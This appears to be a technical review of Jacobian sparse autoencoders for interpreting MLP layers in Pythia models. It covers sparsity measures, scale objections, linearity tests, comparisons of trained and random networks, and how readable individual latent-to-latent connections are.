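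At layer 7 of Pythia-160m, changing the penalty coefficient λ also had a large effect on the number of dead or very rare latents in the output SAE, but a relatively small effect in the input SAE. Farnik and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not been active during the last 10 million training tokens. In Pythia-70m, larger dictionaries improved reconstruction but contained more dead latents, whose number grew faster in the output SAE than in the input SAE. Keeping more latents active per token (a larger k) improved reconstruction and reduced the number of dead latents, but it raises the number of possible connections, which grows with k².

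Threshold counts do not reflect dead latents, because they include only entries between latents active on the same token. Two output dictionaries could therefore have equally sparse Jacobians even if half the latents in one were dead and it described the MLP's output more coarsely.

The trade-off also varies between layers. With λ fixed at 1, reconstruction was generally worse in the middle layers than in the early and late ones, so the main comparison at layer 15 does not come from an especially easy part of the model. Fillingham and colleagues tried twelve non-zero coefficients at each layer of their four-layer toy model and scored the dictionaries by how well the model still predicted as they cut connections. The best coefficient varied almost threefold between layers, and JSAEs beat ordinary TopK SAEs only in the two middle layers. They suggest that they may have missed the right coefficients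 for the other two layers, or that those layers are harder to make sparse in this way.

### Fewer connections or just smaller ones

A low threshold count can mean that influence has become concentrated in a few connections. It can also mean that every entry has simply become smaller. Farnik and colleagues raise this objection themselves and illustrate it with two bell curves centred on zero, one much wider than the other. Suppose that the entries of one Jacobian follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, and those of another follow one with a standard deviation of 0.005. The shares of entries above three thresholds are then:

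| Threshold | Wide curve | Narrow curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 80% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 62% | 4.6% |
| 0.02 | 32% | 0.006% |

Dividing every entry of the first Jacobian by four would give the second, which looks much sparser even though the relative importance of the connections is unchanged. A person trying to understand the MLP would have just as many connections to consider. The objection is serious because shrinking every entry uniformly does lower a penalty on absolute values.

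To tell the two cases apart, Farnik and colleagues treat the Jacobian as one long list of numbers and compute its L_p norms,

‖J‖_p = (Σᵢⱼ |J_ij|^p)^(1/p).

The L1 norm is the sum of absolute values, so many weak entries can make up most of it. Raising p gives more weight to the large entries, and in the limit the norm is simply the largest absolute value. Uniform shrinkage lowers all the norms by the same factor. If only the weak entries shrink, the L1 norm falls but the L4 norm and the maximum hardly change. For example, take a list with one entry of 1 and 99 entries of 0.1:

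| | L1 | L2 | L4 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original list | 10.9 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1 |
| every entry halved | 5.45 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| only the weak entries reduced, to 0.01 | 1.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

Farnik and colleagues computed such norms over 1 million tokens. They conclude that the penalty shrinks the Jacobian slightly but mostly makes it sparser. This is a good test because uniform shrinkage could not produce that pattern. However, they report it only for layer 4 of Pythia-70m, the smallest of the three models, and the threshold counts come from other layers.

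The paper also plots Jacobians after dividing each by its own L2 norm, for layer 15 of Pythia-410m and layer 3 of Pythia-70m. For the Pythia-70m layer, it also uses the L1 norm. The division removes any overall difference in scale, so these plots extend the reply to the layer that matters most for the paper's main claim. They are less direct evidence than the norms, because the L2 norm itself changes when the weak entries shrink.

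The averages in the first table allow another rough check that does not depend on scale. If the absolute values came from a single bell curve, their mean would be 1.18 times their median. For the JSAEs, the mean is 1.5 to 2.8 times the median, so a minority of connections is much stronger than a bell curve would predict. There are no matching figures for ordinary SAEs, whose connections may also vary a good deal in strength, so the ratio does not show how much of this unevenness comes from the penalty.

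### The scale of the activations

In a comment on Farnik's post *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, jacob_drori argued for measures that don't depend on the Jacobian's overall scale, suggesting the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm, or kurtosis. Kurtosis compares the average fourth power of the entries with the square of their variance, and is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

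The same comment pointed out that even these measures depend on how the model scales its activations. Suppose an output feature F depends on a roughly perpendicular input feature G. If we stretch all the model's activations along F's direction and retrain the SAEs, the latent for F will take larger values while the latent for G stays about the same, so the Jacobian entry from G to F grows by the same factor as the stretch. But F depends on G exactly as before, and later layers could compensate for the stretch with smaller weights on F's direction.

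Stretching the activations along one output feature's direction can make the Jacobian look sparser even under a scale-free measure, such as the squared ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm. Suppose two output latents each have two connections of strength 0.1. The squared ratio is then 4, the number of connections. If we stretch the activations tenfold along the direction of one output feature, the entries become 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the squared ratio falls to 2.4. By this measure, the Jacobian appears to have lost more than a third of its connections, although each output latent still depends equally on two inputs.

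Farnik agreed with much of the comment. The team had considered dividing by the L2 norm before counting, but decided against it for their main measure because that norm depends too much on the many ordinary entries and too little on the largest ones. Farnik thought the L4 norm or the maximum more promising. The post also recommends a norm of this kind, but warns that it "comes with its own problems" and leaves proper evaluation to future work. One problem with the maximum is that doubling only the largest entry halves all the others after the division, which may push many of them below the threshold.

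This answer deals with the overall scale but not with stretches along particular directions, because dividing the whole Jacobian by one number cannot undo a change that affects only some of its rows. Multiplying each entry by the input latent's value and dividing it by the output latent's value might work. If the map between them is close to linear, the result is roughly the share of the output latent's value that comes from the input latent. Stretching F's direction would increase the entry and the value of F's latent by the same factor, so the share would stay the same.

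The problem is less severe when both pairs of SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same model, as in the main comparison. They reconstruct the same activations with decoder directions of the same length, so apart from the shrinkage in the output SAE, there is little reason to expect their latents to differ in scale. This reasoning does not apply to comparisons between different models.

### Trained and random transformers

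Farnik and colleagues also compared the trained models with randomly re-initialised versions of them. A network with random weights has not learned anything, so if it looks just as orderly through the same dictionaries, the order may come from the text or from how the dictionaries are trained.

This can happen with ordinary SAEs, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of copies with random weights. In many settings, reconstruction quality and automated interpretability scores were similar for the trained and random models. The interpretability scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave the model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that the same token had no consistent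 representation.

The trained models had more sophisticated latents. In their later layers, latents responded to a wider variety of tokens, while latents in the random models mostly responded to only one or a few. The usual scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve or even strengthen. In their toy experiments, the outputs of a random two-layer MLP could be described fairly sparsely almost regardless of the input. Sparse latents on both sides of an MLP are therefore weak evidence of learned computation, so stronger evidence has to come from the connections between them.

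In the JSAE experiment, the connections did differ between trained and random models. At layer 15 of Pythia-410m and layer 3 of Pythia-70m, Farnik and colleagues found that a smaller share of Jacobian entries exceeded their chosen thresholds in the trained model than in the random one. With ordinary SAEs, the gap was modest. JSAEs made the Jacobian sparser in both the trained and random models, but the relative improvement was much larger in the trained one. Farnik and colleagues infer that training gives the MLP a sparse structure, which ordinary SAEs capture only slightly and the Jacobian penalty helps reveal.

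The scaling objection is strongest for this result, which prompted jacob_drori's comment. If training only multiplied the MLP's output by a small constant, every entry in the Jacobian would shrink by the same factor. The Jacobian would then look sparser by the threshold counts, even though the MLP was doing the same computation. When we compare JSAEs with ordinary SAEs on one model, the MLP's weights are the same, but here they differ, and they enter the Jacobian directly. Halving both of the MLP's weight matrices would reduce the entries to about a quarter of their size if the neurons' slopes stayed the same.

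Much then depends on how the random weights were chosen. Heap and colleagues drew most of theirs with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. They warn that a model's weights may differ greatly in size between the start and end of training, so its original starting weights would be a poor match. Farnik and colleagues say this work inspired their control, but describe their own models only as randomly re-initialised. Matching the variances would rule out the crudest version of the objection, but would not guarantee Jacobians of equal size, because the entries also depend on the slope of the activation function at each neuron's input. If training leaves most neurons with strongly negative inputs, where GELU is nearly flat, most entries will shrink together.

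Even the larger relative improvement in the trained model could come from the penalty shrinking all entries by the same factor, because a constant factor doesn't cancel out when comparing threshold counts. Suppose the entries follow bell curves centered at zero, with standard deviations of 0.08 in the random model and 0.02 in the trained one, and the penalty halves every entry in both. The share of entries with absolute values above 0.01 then falls from 90% to 80% in the random model, but from 62% to 32% in the trained one.

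The coefficient λ causes a similar difficulty because reconstruction error grows with the square of the activations' size, whereas the Jacobian doesn't. Unless the activations are first rescaled to a common size, the same λ gives the Jacobian penalty more weight relative to reconstruction in a model with smaller activations. It would be fairer to choose λ separately for each model so that the SAEs explain the same share of the variance. Matching prediction loss instead wouldn't work because, as Heap and colleagues note, a random model predicts very badly with or without an SAE.

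In reply to jacob_drori, Farnik agreed that more data on this comparison would be useful, but did not consider it a central claim of the paper. The abstract gives it more prominence. In the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, Farnik and colleagues conclude that language models seem to acquire their sparse connections during training. That may well be true, but threshold counts alone do not establish it. An easy next step would be to compare the L_p norms for the trained and random models, because a difference in scale alone would change every norm by the same factor.

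## Whether the map between latents is close to linear

All these measures treat a near-zero Jacobian entry as a missing connection. But a derivative describes only small changes, so it can be zero at one point even though the output depends on the input, as in the earlier example of x₂². The same could happen with a strong connection in an MLP. If the map between latents has few connections, its Jacobian must be sparse, but a sparse Jacobian doesn't in general imply few connections. It does if the map is close to linear, because a straight line has the same slope everywhere, so a slope near zero rules out a large effect.

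### Changing one latent at a time

Farnik and colleagues ran two tests of linearity on the latent-to-latent map f_s. In the first, they picked a random pair of active latents on a token, one on each side of the MLP, and varied the input latent from 0 to 5, or to 1 above its actual value if that was higher, while holding the other input latents fixed. They then sorted the curves by shape. In the second, they subtracted 1 from an input latent and compared the change in the output latent with the Jacobian entry. If the map were linear, the two would be the same size. The median active input latent has a value of 2.5, so subtracting 1 changes it substantially but leaves it well above zero.

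| Test | Model and layer | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| shape of the curve | probably Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 10,000 curves | 88% linear, 10% flat and then linear after a jump, 2% neither |
| subtracting 1 | Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 10 million pairs | 97.7% agree with the Jacobian |
| subtracting 1 | Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 10,000 pairs | 97.5% agree with the Jacobian |

The paper doesn't name the model behind the 88% figure, but its plots of individual curves come from the Pythia-70m layer. Most of the curves in the "neither" group bend slowly, so the slope at one point still approximates the slope elsewhere on the curve fairly well. At layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the share of linear curves was noticeably higher for JSAEs than for ordinary SAEs, so the penalty seems to make the map more linear as well as sparser.

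These percentages are less impressive than they look, because agreement is easy when most entries are near zero. The median pair in Pythia-410m has an average entry of about 0.0007. If subtracting 1 changed the output latent by 0.002, the Jacobian would be wrong by a factor of three, but both numbers would be negligible and would probably count as agreeing. A pair with no connection can also pass the shape test, because a flat line is straight. Some of the JSAEs' advantage over ordinary SAEs may have the same cause, since the penalty flattens curves. The percentages also pool strong and weak connections, so they don't show how often the Jacobian is right for pairs with large entries, which would be more informative.

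### The missed connections

In about 2 to 2.5% of pairs, the Jacobian entry is near zero, but subtracting 1 from the input latent changes the output latent a lot. In the Pythia-70m sample, these pairs made up 2.1%, and scattered outliers made up another 0.4%. These failures are more worrying than the percentage suggests, because with 1,024 pairs per token, 2 to 2.5% comes to roughly 20 to 26 missed connections per token.

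This number matters because strong connections are also rare. The mean and standard deviation given earlier for Pythia-410m allow at most about five pairs in 1,024 to have an average entry above 0.05, whatever the shape of the distribution. The calculation gives rare and common pairs equal weight, so a real token may have more of these pairs. Still, the connections that the Jacobian misses could easily outnumber the strong ones it shows.

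Farnik and colleagues traced most of the failures to curves with a jump. When the input latent's actual value lies just above the jump, subtracting 1 moves it onto the flat part of the curve, where the output latent is zero. The slope at the actual value does not reflect this drop.

The jump almost certainly comes from the output SAE. GELU is smooth, so the MLP cannot produce a sudden drop, but TopK sets a latent to zero as soon as 32 others have higher scores. If the slope is near zero, the output latent's own score has hardly moved. Most likely it was among the weakest of the 32 active latents, and a small change in scores let another latent replace it. The failure rate fits this account. If 2.1 to 2.5% of pairs fail, lowering one input latent by 1 pushes out an average of 0.7 to 0.8 of the 32 output latents.

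On this reading, the missed connections are mostly changes in the ranking of weak latents, which is less worrying than a hidden computation in the MLP. They still matter to anyone who uses the output SAE to decide which features are present. TopK normally keeps 32 latents, so when one drops out, another replaces it. The replacement was inactive before the change, so its Jacobian entry was zero by definition, and the tests, which covered only latents that were already active, left it out. The true number of missed effects may therefore be about twice what the tests found.

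Switching an input latent off completely would probably expose more failures than subtracting 1. In the shape test, 10% of curves had a jump somewhere in the range, while subtracting 1 crossed a jump in 2.1% of pairs. Some of the remaining jumps lie above the latent's actual value, so lowering it would never reach them, but others must lie between zero and the point that the test reached. Repeating the subtraction test on the output latents' scores before TopK would show whether TopK causes the cluster of failures. If the cluster remained, the MLP itself would be doing something that the Jacobian misses.

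### Linear in each latent, or in all of them together

Both tests change one latent at a time, so they don't measure what happens when several change together. For example, the function f(a, b) = ab, a product like the one in the gated neuron described earlier, would pass both tests because its graph against a is a straight line when b is fixed. But the slope of that line is b, so the strength of the connection from a depends entirely on b.

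"Mostly linear" can therefore mean at least three things:

- **One-at-a-time linearity:** the output latent follows a straight line when one input latent changes and the others stay fixed. The function ab has this property.
- **Joint linearity:** when several input latents change together on a token, their separate effects add up. The function ab lacks this property.
- **Context-independent linearity:** the slopes are the same on every token, so one fixed table describes all the connections. The function ab lacks this too, because its slope in a is b.

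Farnik and colleagues tested linearity by varying one input latent at a time. This is enough to support their reading of a single Jacobian entry, apart from the jumps. It doesn't show that we can add the entries to predict the combined effect of several latents, or that a connection has the same strength on every token.

A quadratic approximation makes the gap precise. Around a given token, we can write an output latent's score before TopK as

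score ≈ c + Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ + Σⱼ qⱼⱼsⱼ² + Σ_{j<m} qⱼₘsⱼsₘ,

where the s are the active input latents. One-at-a-time linearity requires only the coefficients of the squares, qⱼⱼ, to be zero. Joint linearity also requires the coefficients of the products, qⱼₘ, to be zero. With 32 active latents, there are 32 squares and 496 products, and tests that change one latent at a time give information only about the squares.

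The closed form for the Jacobian extends easily to these coefficients. For output latent i and two different input latents j and m,

qⱼₘ = Σ_ℓ A_iℓ φ″(z_ℓ) B_ℓj B_ℓm,

where A and B are the same two factors as before and φ″ measures how sharply a neuron's function bends at its current input. For a square, the formula has B_ℓj² in place of the product and an extra factor of one half. Farnik and colleagues measured second derivatives along single latents, which correspond to the squares, and found them extremely small on average.

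There are two ways for the squares to be small. If the neurons barely bend over the relevant range, each term in the sum is small, and the products will be small as well. But the terms could also be large and cancel. Take two GELU neurons with inputs a + b and a − b, and subtract the second neuron's output from the first's. For small inputs, GELU is approximately z/2 + 0.4z², so the result is about

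b + 1.6ab.

The squares cancel, leaving the product. An ordinary MLP can therefore multiply two latents while looking perfectly linear in each, even without the built-in multiplication of a gated MLP. All the products for one token come to 32 × 32 × 32, or about 33,000, numbers. That is far more than the Jacobian needs, but computing them on a sample of tokens is manageable and would show which of the two explanations is right.

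*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) gives some reason to think that an approximation of this kind can capture most of what an MLP does. It derives the best linear and quadratic approximations to MLPs and gated units directly from the weights. The quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs, even at the end of training, when the networks studied were most complex. If this carries over to the layers used for JSAEs, interactions among three or more latents should matter little. The result doesn't show how large the pairwise interactions are, because a quadratic function can fit well whether its product terms are large or small.

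### Evidence on joint effects

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured joint effects directly, though over a longer stretch of the model. For each prompt, they took the 16 strongest SAE latents at one layer and token position and removed random subsets of them. After each removal, they ran the rest of the model and recorded a score for its behaviour, such as its preference for the correct verb form. They fitted an additive model to these scores, in which each latent has a fixed effect and the effects of the remaining latents are summed. The additivity residual is the share of the variation in the score that this sum does not explain.

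A residual of a few percent may represent more interaction than a reader would expect. Suppose two latents each have the value 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the score is their product. The score is then 1 if both are present and 0 in the other three cases. The best additive fit is off by one quarter in every case, so its mean squared error is 1/16, while the variance of the score is 3/16. The residual is therefore only one third of the variance, even though neither latent has any effect without the other.

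Across 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, the median residual was always above zero, but often small. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it was about 2%, compared with 12% when Ma and colleagues replaced the latents' contributions with random rotations that had the same span and total. SAE latents had lower residuals than the rotations in all 18 main comparisons. Adding a term for each pair of latents also improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. The additive model already ranked subsets very well, so for many purposes the pair terms add little.

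Additivity held much less well in a steering experiment, where the researchers added combinations of 16 published SAE directions to Llama-3.1 8B and measured its answers to exam questions. The additive model left 64% of the variation unexplained, and even the pairwise model left 39%. The additions may have pushed the activations further from their usual range than removing active latents does. A good fit on small or ordinary changes therefore doesn't reliably predict a good fit on large artificial ones.

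These results are only indirect evidence about a single MLP. The measured effects pass through all the later layers, including attention and normalization, and any of these can create interactions. A low residual also does not show that each MLP is jointly linear, because the skip connections carry much of the signal past the MLPs and could hide their contribution. The residual would be exactly zero if everything after the chosen layer were linear over the tested range, so its positive values show that something after that layer is nonlinear.

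The method would transfer well to a JSAE. One could remove random subsets of its 32 input latents, run only the MLP, and record each output latent instead of the model's behaviour. An additive model would need 33 coefficients and a pairwise model 529, and each trial would take very little compute. This would test joint linearity across the MLP, where the Jacobian penalty relies on it.

How linear the map looks also depends on what the dictionary represents with a single latent. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou et al., 2026) changes the SAE's decoder to use products of two or three latents in addition to the usual weighted sum. In one of its examples from GPT-2 small, the latents for "star" and "coffee" interact in a text about Starbucks. An ordinary SAE must either use a separate latent for the company or represent it as "star" and "coffee" happening to occur together.

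If the dictionary has a Starbucks latent, an MLP's response to Starbucks can be linear in that latent, but if it has only "star" and "coffee" latents, the response has to depend on their combination. A dictionary can therefore make the map more linear by giving common combinations their own latents, though this requires more latents and connections. Perhaps JSAEs do some of this, which would help explain their higher share of linear curves, but the published tests don't measure this.

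PolySAE gives no evidence that activations require products. With TopK, its reconstruction error on the residual stream at layer 15 of Pythia-410m was slightly higher than an ordinary SAE's (0.04 against 0.03). But its individual latents were better at identifying labelled properties of texts, scoring 77 out of 100 on average against 71. Koromilas and colleagues found almost no correlation between the strength of a learned interaction and how often the two latents occurred together, so the products don't merely record common pairs. These results are all about describing one activation vector, with no MLP in between. If a PolySAE decoder came before the MLP, a latent's effect on the MLP's input would depend on the other active latents, and the Jacobian's formula would need to include that dependence.

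### Whether the slopes stay the same across tokens

A fixed table of connections would be the most useful outcome for interpreting the MLP, since it would apply to every token. The Jacobian varies from token to token, as the example with two ReLU neurons showed, and Farnik and colleagues' summary statistics allow a rough estimate of how much. For each pair of latents, they recorded how much the Jacobian entry varied across the tokens on which both were active.

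| Model and layer | Average size of an entry | Average standard deviation across tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 0.0133 | 0.0041 | 30% |
| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 0.0072 | 0.0021 | 29% |
| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 0.0019 | 0.0009 | 46% |

The slopes are fairly stable but far from constant. They probably vary more than measured, because the median pair was active together on only two to six tokens, depending on the model, and a pair active together on only one token shows no variation.

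In an earlier experiment, *Finding Sparse Linear Connections between Features in LLMs*, Riggs and colleagues (2023) took ordinary SAEs from before and after the MLPs of Pythia-70m and trained a single matrix to predict the output latents from the input latents on all tokens. For most output latents, the matrix did almost as well as a small MLP trained on the same task. Some of the resulting formulas were easy to read. In layer 1, for example, one output latent was approximately 0.26 times a latent for "former" plus 0.23 times one for "old" plus 0.10 times one for "young".

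A few latents fitted very badly. Many of these had very large activations and responded to the first tokens of a text or its first full stop or line break. The post describes its threshold for a good fit as somewhat arbitrary. The threshold is also easier for rare latents to meet, because the error is averaged over all tokens and a latent that is nearly always zero is easy to predict on most of them. The post describes its connections as correlational. A matrix fitted to activations can give weight to an input latent that tends to occur alongside the real cause, whereas a Jacobian entry describes what the MLP does when the input changes.

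Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, tested the strongest version of the claim without using latents. Balogh replaced the whole MLP in one layer at a time with the linear map that best fitted its inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens, then measured the rise in perplexity (how uncertain the model is about the next token). If such a map W reproduced the MLP well, the single table E_y W D_x would give the slopes between input latents and output scores on all tokens.

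The degradation varied widely by layer. Among the six layers tested in Pythia-410M, it ranged from 3.1% at layer 12 to 28.6% at layer 6. Layer 15, where Farnik and colleagues ran their main tests, was not one of the six. In Pythia-160M, the degradation ranged from 8.6% to 118% across the layers tested. A small degradation doesn't prove that a layer is nearly linear, because the model may not rely on that layer much. The comparison to make is with the degradation from deleting the MLP altogether. But the large degradations do show that some of these MLPs cannot have the same slopes on every token, even if they look linear when one latent changes at a time.

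There is also no simple list of tokens on which the slopes can be trusted. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, Balogh identified 221 tokens for which the linear replacement consistently hurt performance in one set of Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that also appeared in another set, the replacement still hurt performance for only 47, and for 40 the linear map did better than the MLP. The surrounding text predicted the need for nonlinearity about as well as the full activation did, but neither predicted it well. A workable description may therefore need several tables and a rule for choosing between them. A 2025 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread takes this approach, replacing an MLP with a collection of linear transforms, only a few of which are active on any token.

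## What individual connections look like to a reader

A sparse, nearly linear map helps with interpretation only if a person can say what its connections do. This requires understanding first the latents at both ends, and then what the input latent contributes to the output latent. That contribution is harder to check and has received much less attention.

### Scoring the latents

A dictionary has tens of thousands of latents, so researchers use language models to label them and to grade the labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the pipeline that Farnik and colleagues use. One language model receives 40 short passages in which a latent is active and writes an explanation of what they have in common. A second model then receives the explanation and new passages. In the test called fuzzing, each passage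 comes with highlighted tokens, and the model predicts whether the latent is active on them. If the explanation is "words for going back", the model should accept a highlight on "retreat" and reject one on "snacks".

Farnik and colleagues ran this test on every odd-numbered layer of Pythia-410m and every layer of Pythia-70m, and JSAEs scored about the same as ordinary SAEs. In *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik adds that JSAEs may be slightly ahead, though perhaps only by chance. These results address the worry that training with the penalty might remove connections by producing latents that are harder to describe.

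According to Paulo and colleagues, an explanation can do well on fuzzing by naming the right tokens, even if it misses the context they need. Their detection test, in which the model judges whole passages without highlights, is better at revealing this. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) argues that all such scores measure a latent only indirectly, because they also depend on how the explanation was produced. Latents from random transformers also often score about as well as latents from trained ones, although Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap in small models such as Pythia-70m, which narrowed as the models grew. Equal scores therefore suggest that JSAE latents are as easy to describe as ordinary ones, but not that they are steps in a learned computation.

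### Five strong connections

Farnik and colleagues ranked the pairs of latents from their 10,000 web documents by average absolute Jacobian entry. For each of the top 32 pairs, they collected 16-token passages, favouring those with the largest entries. They published five pairs from layer 15 of Pythia-410m, with twelve passages for each, to illustrate the patterns they had seen.

The last column of the table below estimates the share of the output latent's value that comes from the input latent, calculated as the Jacobian entry times the input value, divided by the output value. The shares are rough because the published figures are the largest values in each passage and may belong to different tokens.

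| What the latents respond to | Largest entry | Input latent's value | Output latent's value | Median share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative contractions | 0.40 | 17–22 | 5.7–7.4 | 116% |
| "there" and a following modal verb | 0.33 | 0.5–7.6 | 4.5–5.0 | 5% |
| German proper names | 0.28 | 1.1–3.5 | 0.6–1.4 | 55% |
| "non-" | 0.25 | 15–18 | 3.6–4.4 | 105% |
| food service | 0.23 | 1.0–5.8 | 0.9–3.4 | 22% |

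The contraction pair is the easiest to interpret. The tokenizer splits "didn't" into "didn" and "'t", and both latents are active on the piece before "'t" in contractions such as "didn't", "couldn't" and "isn't". In the "non-" pair, both latents are strongly active on that prefix, as in "non-surgical" and "non-profit". In each of these pairs, the input latent can account for all of the output latent's value. A share slightly above 100% means that everything else combined slightly lowers the output.

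The labels for the German and food pairs fit less well. The German passages include "Greifswald" and "Steppenwolf", but also Bergen County and an Indonesian phrase containing "Bergaransi". Perhaps these latents respond to strings of letters that look German, whatever the language. Most of the food passages mention things like chefs, breweries or chocolate, but one is about a theatre's repertory production and another is about ordering something in a different colour.

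In the "there" pair, according to Farnik and colleagues, the input latent is weakly active on "there" and strongly active on a modal verb after it, such as "may" or "would", while the output latent is active on both. Only two of the twelve passages contain such a verb. In nine of the other ten, the input latent never reaches a value of 1 and supplies only about 3 to 7% of the output latent's activity, so the rest must come from other input latents or from the constant offsets. The connection still ranks among the strongest because a Jacobian entry measures the effect per unit of input, however small the input is.

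### Copying or combining

In most of these pairs, both latents are active on the same tokens, so the connection looks like a feature that the MLP passes along. Features often persist between layers. When Fillingham and colleagues let the dictionary at each layer of their toy model reuse latents from earlier layers, 55 to 75% of the active latents were reused. But that experiment covered the residual stream, where the skip connection preserves features automatically. A JSAE covers only what the MLP adds, so a copied feature would mean that the MLP is writing something the stream already contains, perhaps to strengthen it.

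The two latents may instead have different roles even though they are active on the same tokens, and lists of active tokens can't rule this out. After "didn", the next token is almost always "'t". The input latent might represent that the current token is "didn" or something similar, and the output latent might represent the prediction that "'t" comes next. The MLP would then be doing real computation by turning a fact about the text into a prediction.

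Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that, when activated, makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. For latents like this, they propose intervention scoring, which measures how much manipulating the latent makes its explanation easier to guess from the text the model writes. Applying the same test to the output latent of the contraction pair would show whether it promotes "'t".

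If the strongest connections are copies, a much simpler method might find them. In a comment on Farnik's post, Balagansky suggests that matching the most similar input and output features explains a good deal and makes a good baseline. To improve on that baseline, a JSAE would have to reveal connections that such matching misses.

The most useful connections would combine features. Suppose an output latent is active on "bank" only when it means the side of a river. One of its inputs might be active on every "bank" and another throughout passages about rivers, with the output active only where the two overlap. Demonstrating this would require listing all the important inputs to the output latent and showing that removing either of these two switches it off. The preprint contains no such example, because its tables show one input at a time.

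Ranking pairs by the strength of their Jacobian entries also makes combinations of features harder to find. Suppose an output latent has a value of 4 and its inputs each have a value of 10. An input that supplies the whole value has an entry of 0.4, while four inputs that contribute equally have entries of only 0.1 each. A list of the strongest entries will therefore favour copies even if combinations are common, so the five pairs are weak evidence of how often the MLP combines features. A fairer sample would pick output latents at random and, for each, list every input that supplies more than, say, a tenth of its value.

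### Choosing examples for a label

In a sample of 10,000 tokens from Pythia-70m, the correlations among the two latents' values and the Jacobian entry between them were mostly around 0.1, so one quantity accounts for only about 1% of the variation in another. Farnik and colleagues had expected stronger correlations.

If the map is close to linear, the slope should hardly depend on how active the input latent is, so a weak correlation for the Jacobian entry is not a concern. Weak correlations between the two latents' values are also unsurprising, since most pairs have almost no connection. In the contraction pair, however, the output latent tends to be higher in passages where the input latent is higher.

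The passages where a latent is most active are not generally the ones where its connection is strongest, so someone labelling a connection can't just reuse the examples collected for the latents. In the "there" pair, ranking passages by the input latent's value would put the modal verbs first, while ranking by the Jacobian entry mostly brings up plain "there is". Ranking by the product of the two seems better, because it estimates how much the input latent contributed on each token.

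Even with a good ranking, there may be too few examples. The table shows how many times a pair of latents was active together in the 10,000 documents, excluding pairs that never were.

| Model and layer | Median occurrences | Mean occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 3 | 179 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 2 | 63 |
| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 6 | 119 |

The median pair has far fewer than the 40 examples that Paulo and colleagues use to write an explanation. More text would help only somewhat, because it would also add new rare pairs. With so few examples, any label for a typical connection is close to a guess, and no examples are left to test it on.

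The mean number of occurrences per pair is much higher than the median because a small number of common pairs account for most of the activity. In Pythia-410m, the rarer half of the pairs account for at most 2.5% of all occurrences, and pairs with fewer than 40 occurrences account for at most about a third. An interpreter could ignore most rare pairs and still label connections that cover much of what the MLP does on ordinary text. This would work poorly for finding unusual behaviour, which may depend on rare connections.

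A label for a connection also needs to indicate whether the input latent raises or lowers the output latent. In all three models, the median pair has a negative average entry, so in more than half of the pairs the input latent tends to lower the output latent. None of the descriptions of the five published pairs mentions suppression. A list of tokens on which both latents are active doesn't reveal it either, because the output latent is active on those tokens despite the connection.

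Other work suggests that connections can be labelled automatically. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) applies fuzzing to the signals that pass between a model's attention heads and MLPs, and attaches a written description to each connection, such as an association between time expressions and entities. By contrast, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automatically labels features, so a reader has to work out the connections from the labels at each end.

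Fuzzing could be adapted to JSAEs, but the choice of counterexamples would matter. If they were random tokens, a description of the output latent alone would score well without explaining the connection. A stricter test would use tokens on which the output latent is active but the connection's input latent contributes little. In the river example, a good label for the connection from the general "bank" latent would have to distinguish that latent's contribution from that of the river context. If the output latent simply copied the input latent, there would be few such tokens, and "the same feature" would be a sufficient label.

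### Criticism and later case studies

Farnik and colleagues describe the strongest pairs as generally interpretable, but they say that interpreting them properly is a subtle and complex problem, which they leave to future work. In the lay summary accompanying the conference version, they make the much stronger claim that the surviving connections "form a small, readable circuit" in which researchers can more easily trace cause and effect. Five pairs of latents, most of them active on the same tokens, are not enough to support that claim.

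One commenter on Farnik's post similarly wrote that the paper would be much more compelling with "a clear win on some interp metric, or some compelling qualitative example". Farnik replied "Completely agree!" and blamed a shortage of engineering time. The similar fuzzing scores show only that the latents got no worse, so they are not a clear win.

As of late 2026, no later case study of individual JSAE connections appears to have filled this gap. Fillingham and colleagues trained JSAEs again, but their benchmark doesn't require anyone to read the connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) warns that a circuit's size is only a proxy for its interpretability. Its evidence includes three tasks whose circuits researchers interpreted by hand, checking their descriptions of the nodes by changing activations. For dictionaries with a fixed set of connections, *sparsely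 connected cross layer transcoders* presents a few non-cherry-picked case studies and reports that the connections are often, but not always, interpretable. A comparable random sample from a JSAE would be more informative than another list of its strongest pairs.

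## Testing the connections by cutting them

A connection can be easy to label and still have little effect on the model's predictions. One way to measure that effect is to cut connections and see how much the predictions change. Fillingham and colleagues built a benchmark called SCALAR (Sparse Connectivity Assessment of Latent Activation Relationships) around this idea, and used it for what appears to be the only test of JSAEs by an outside team.

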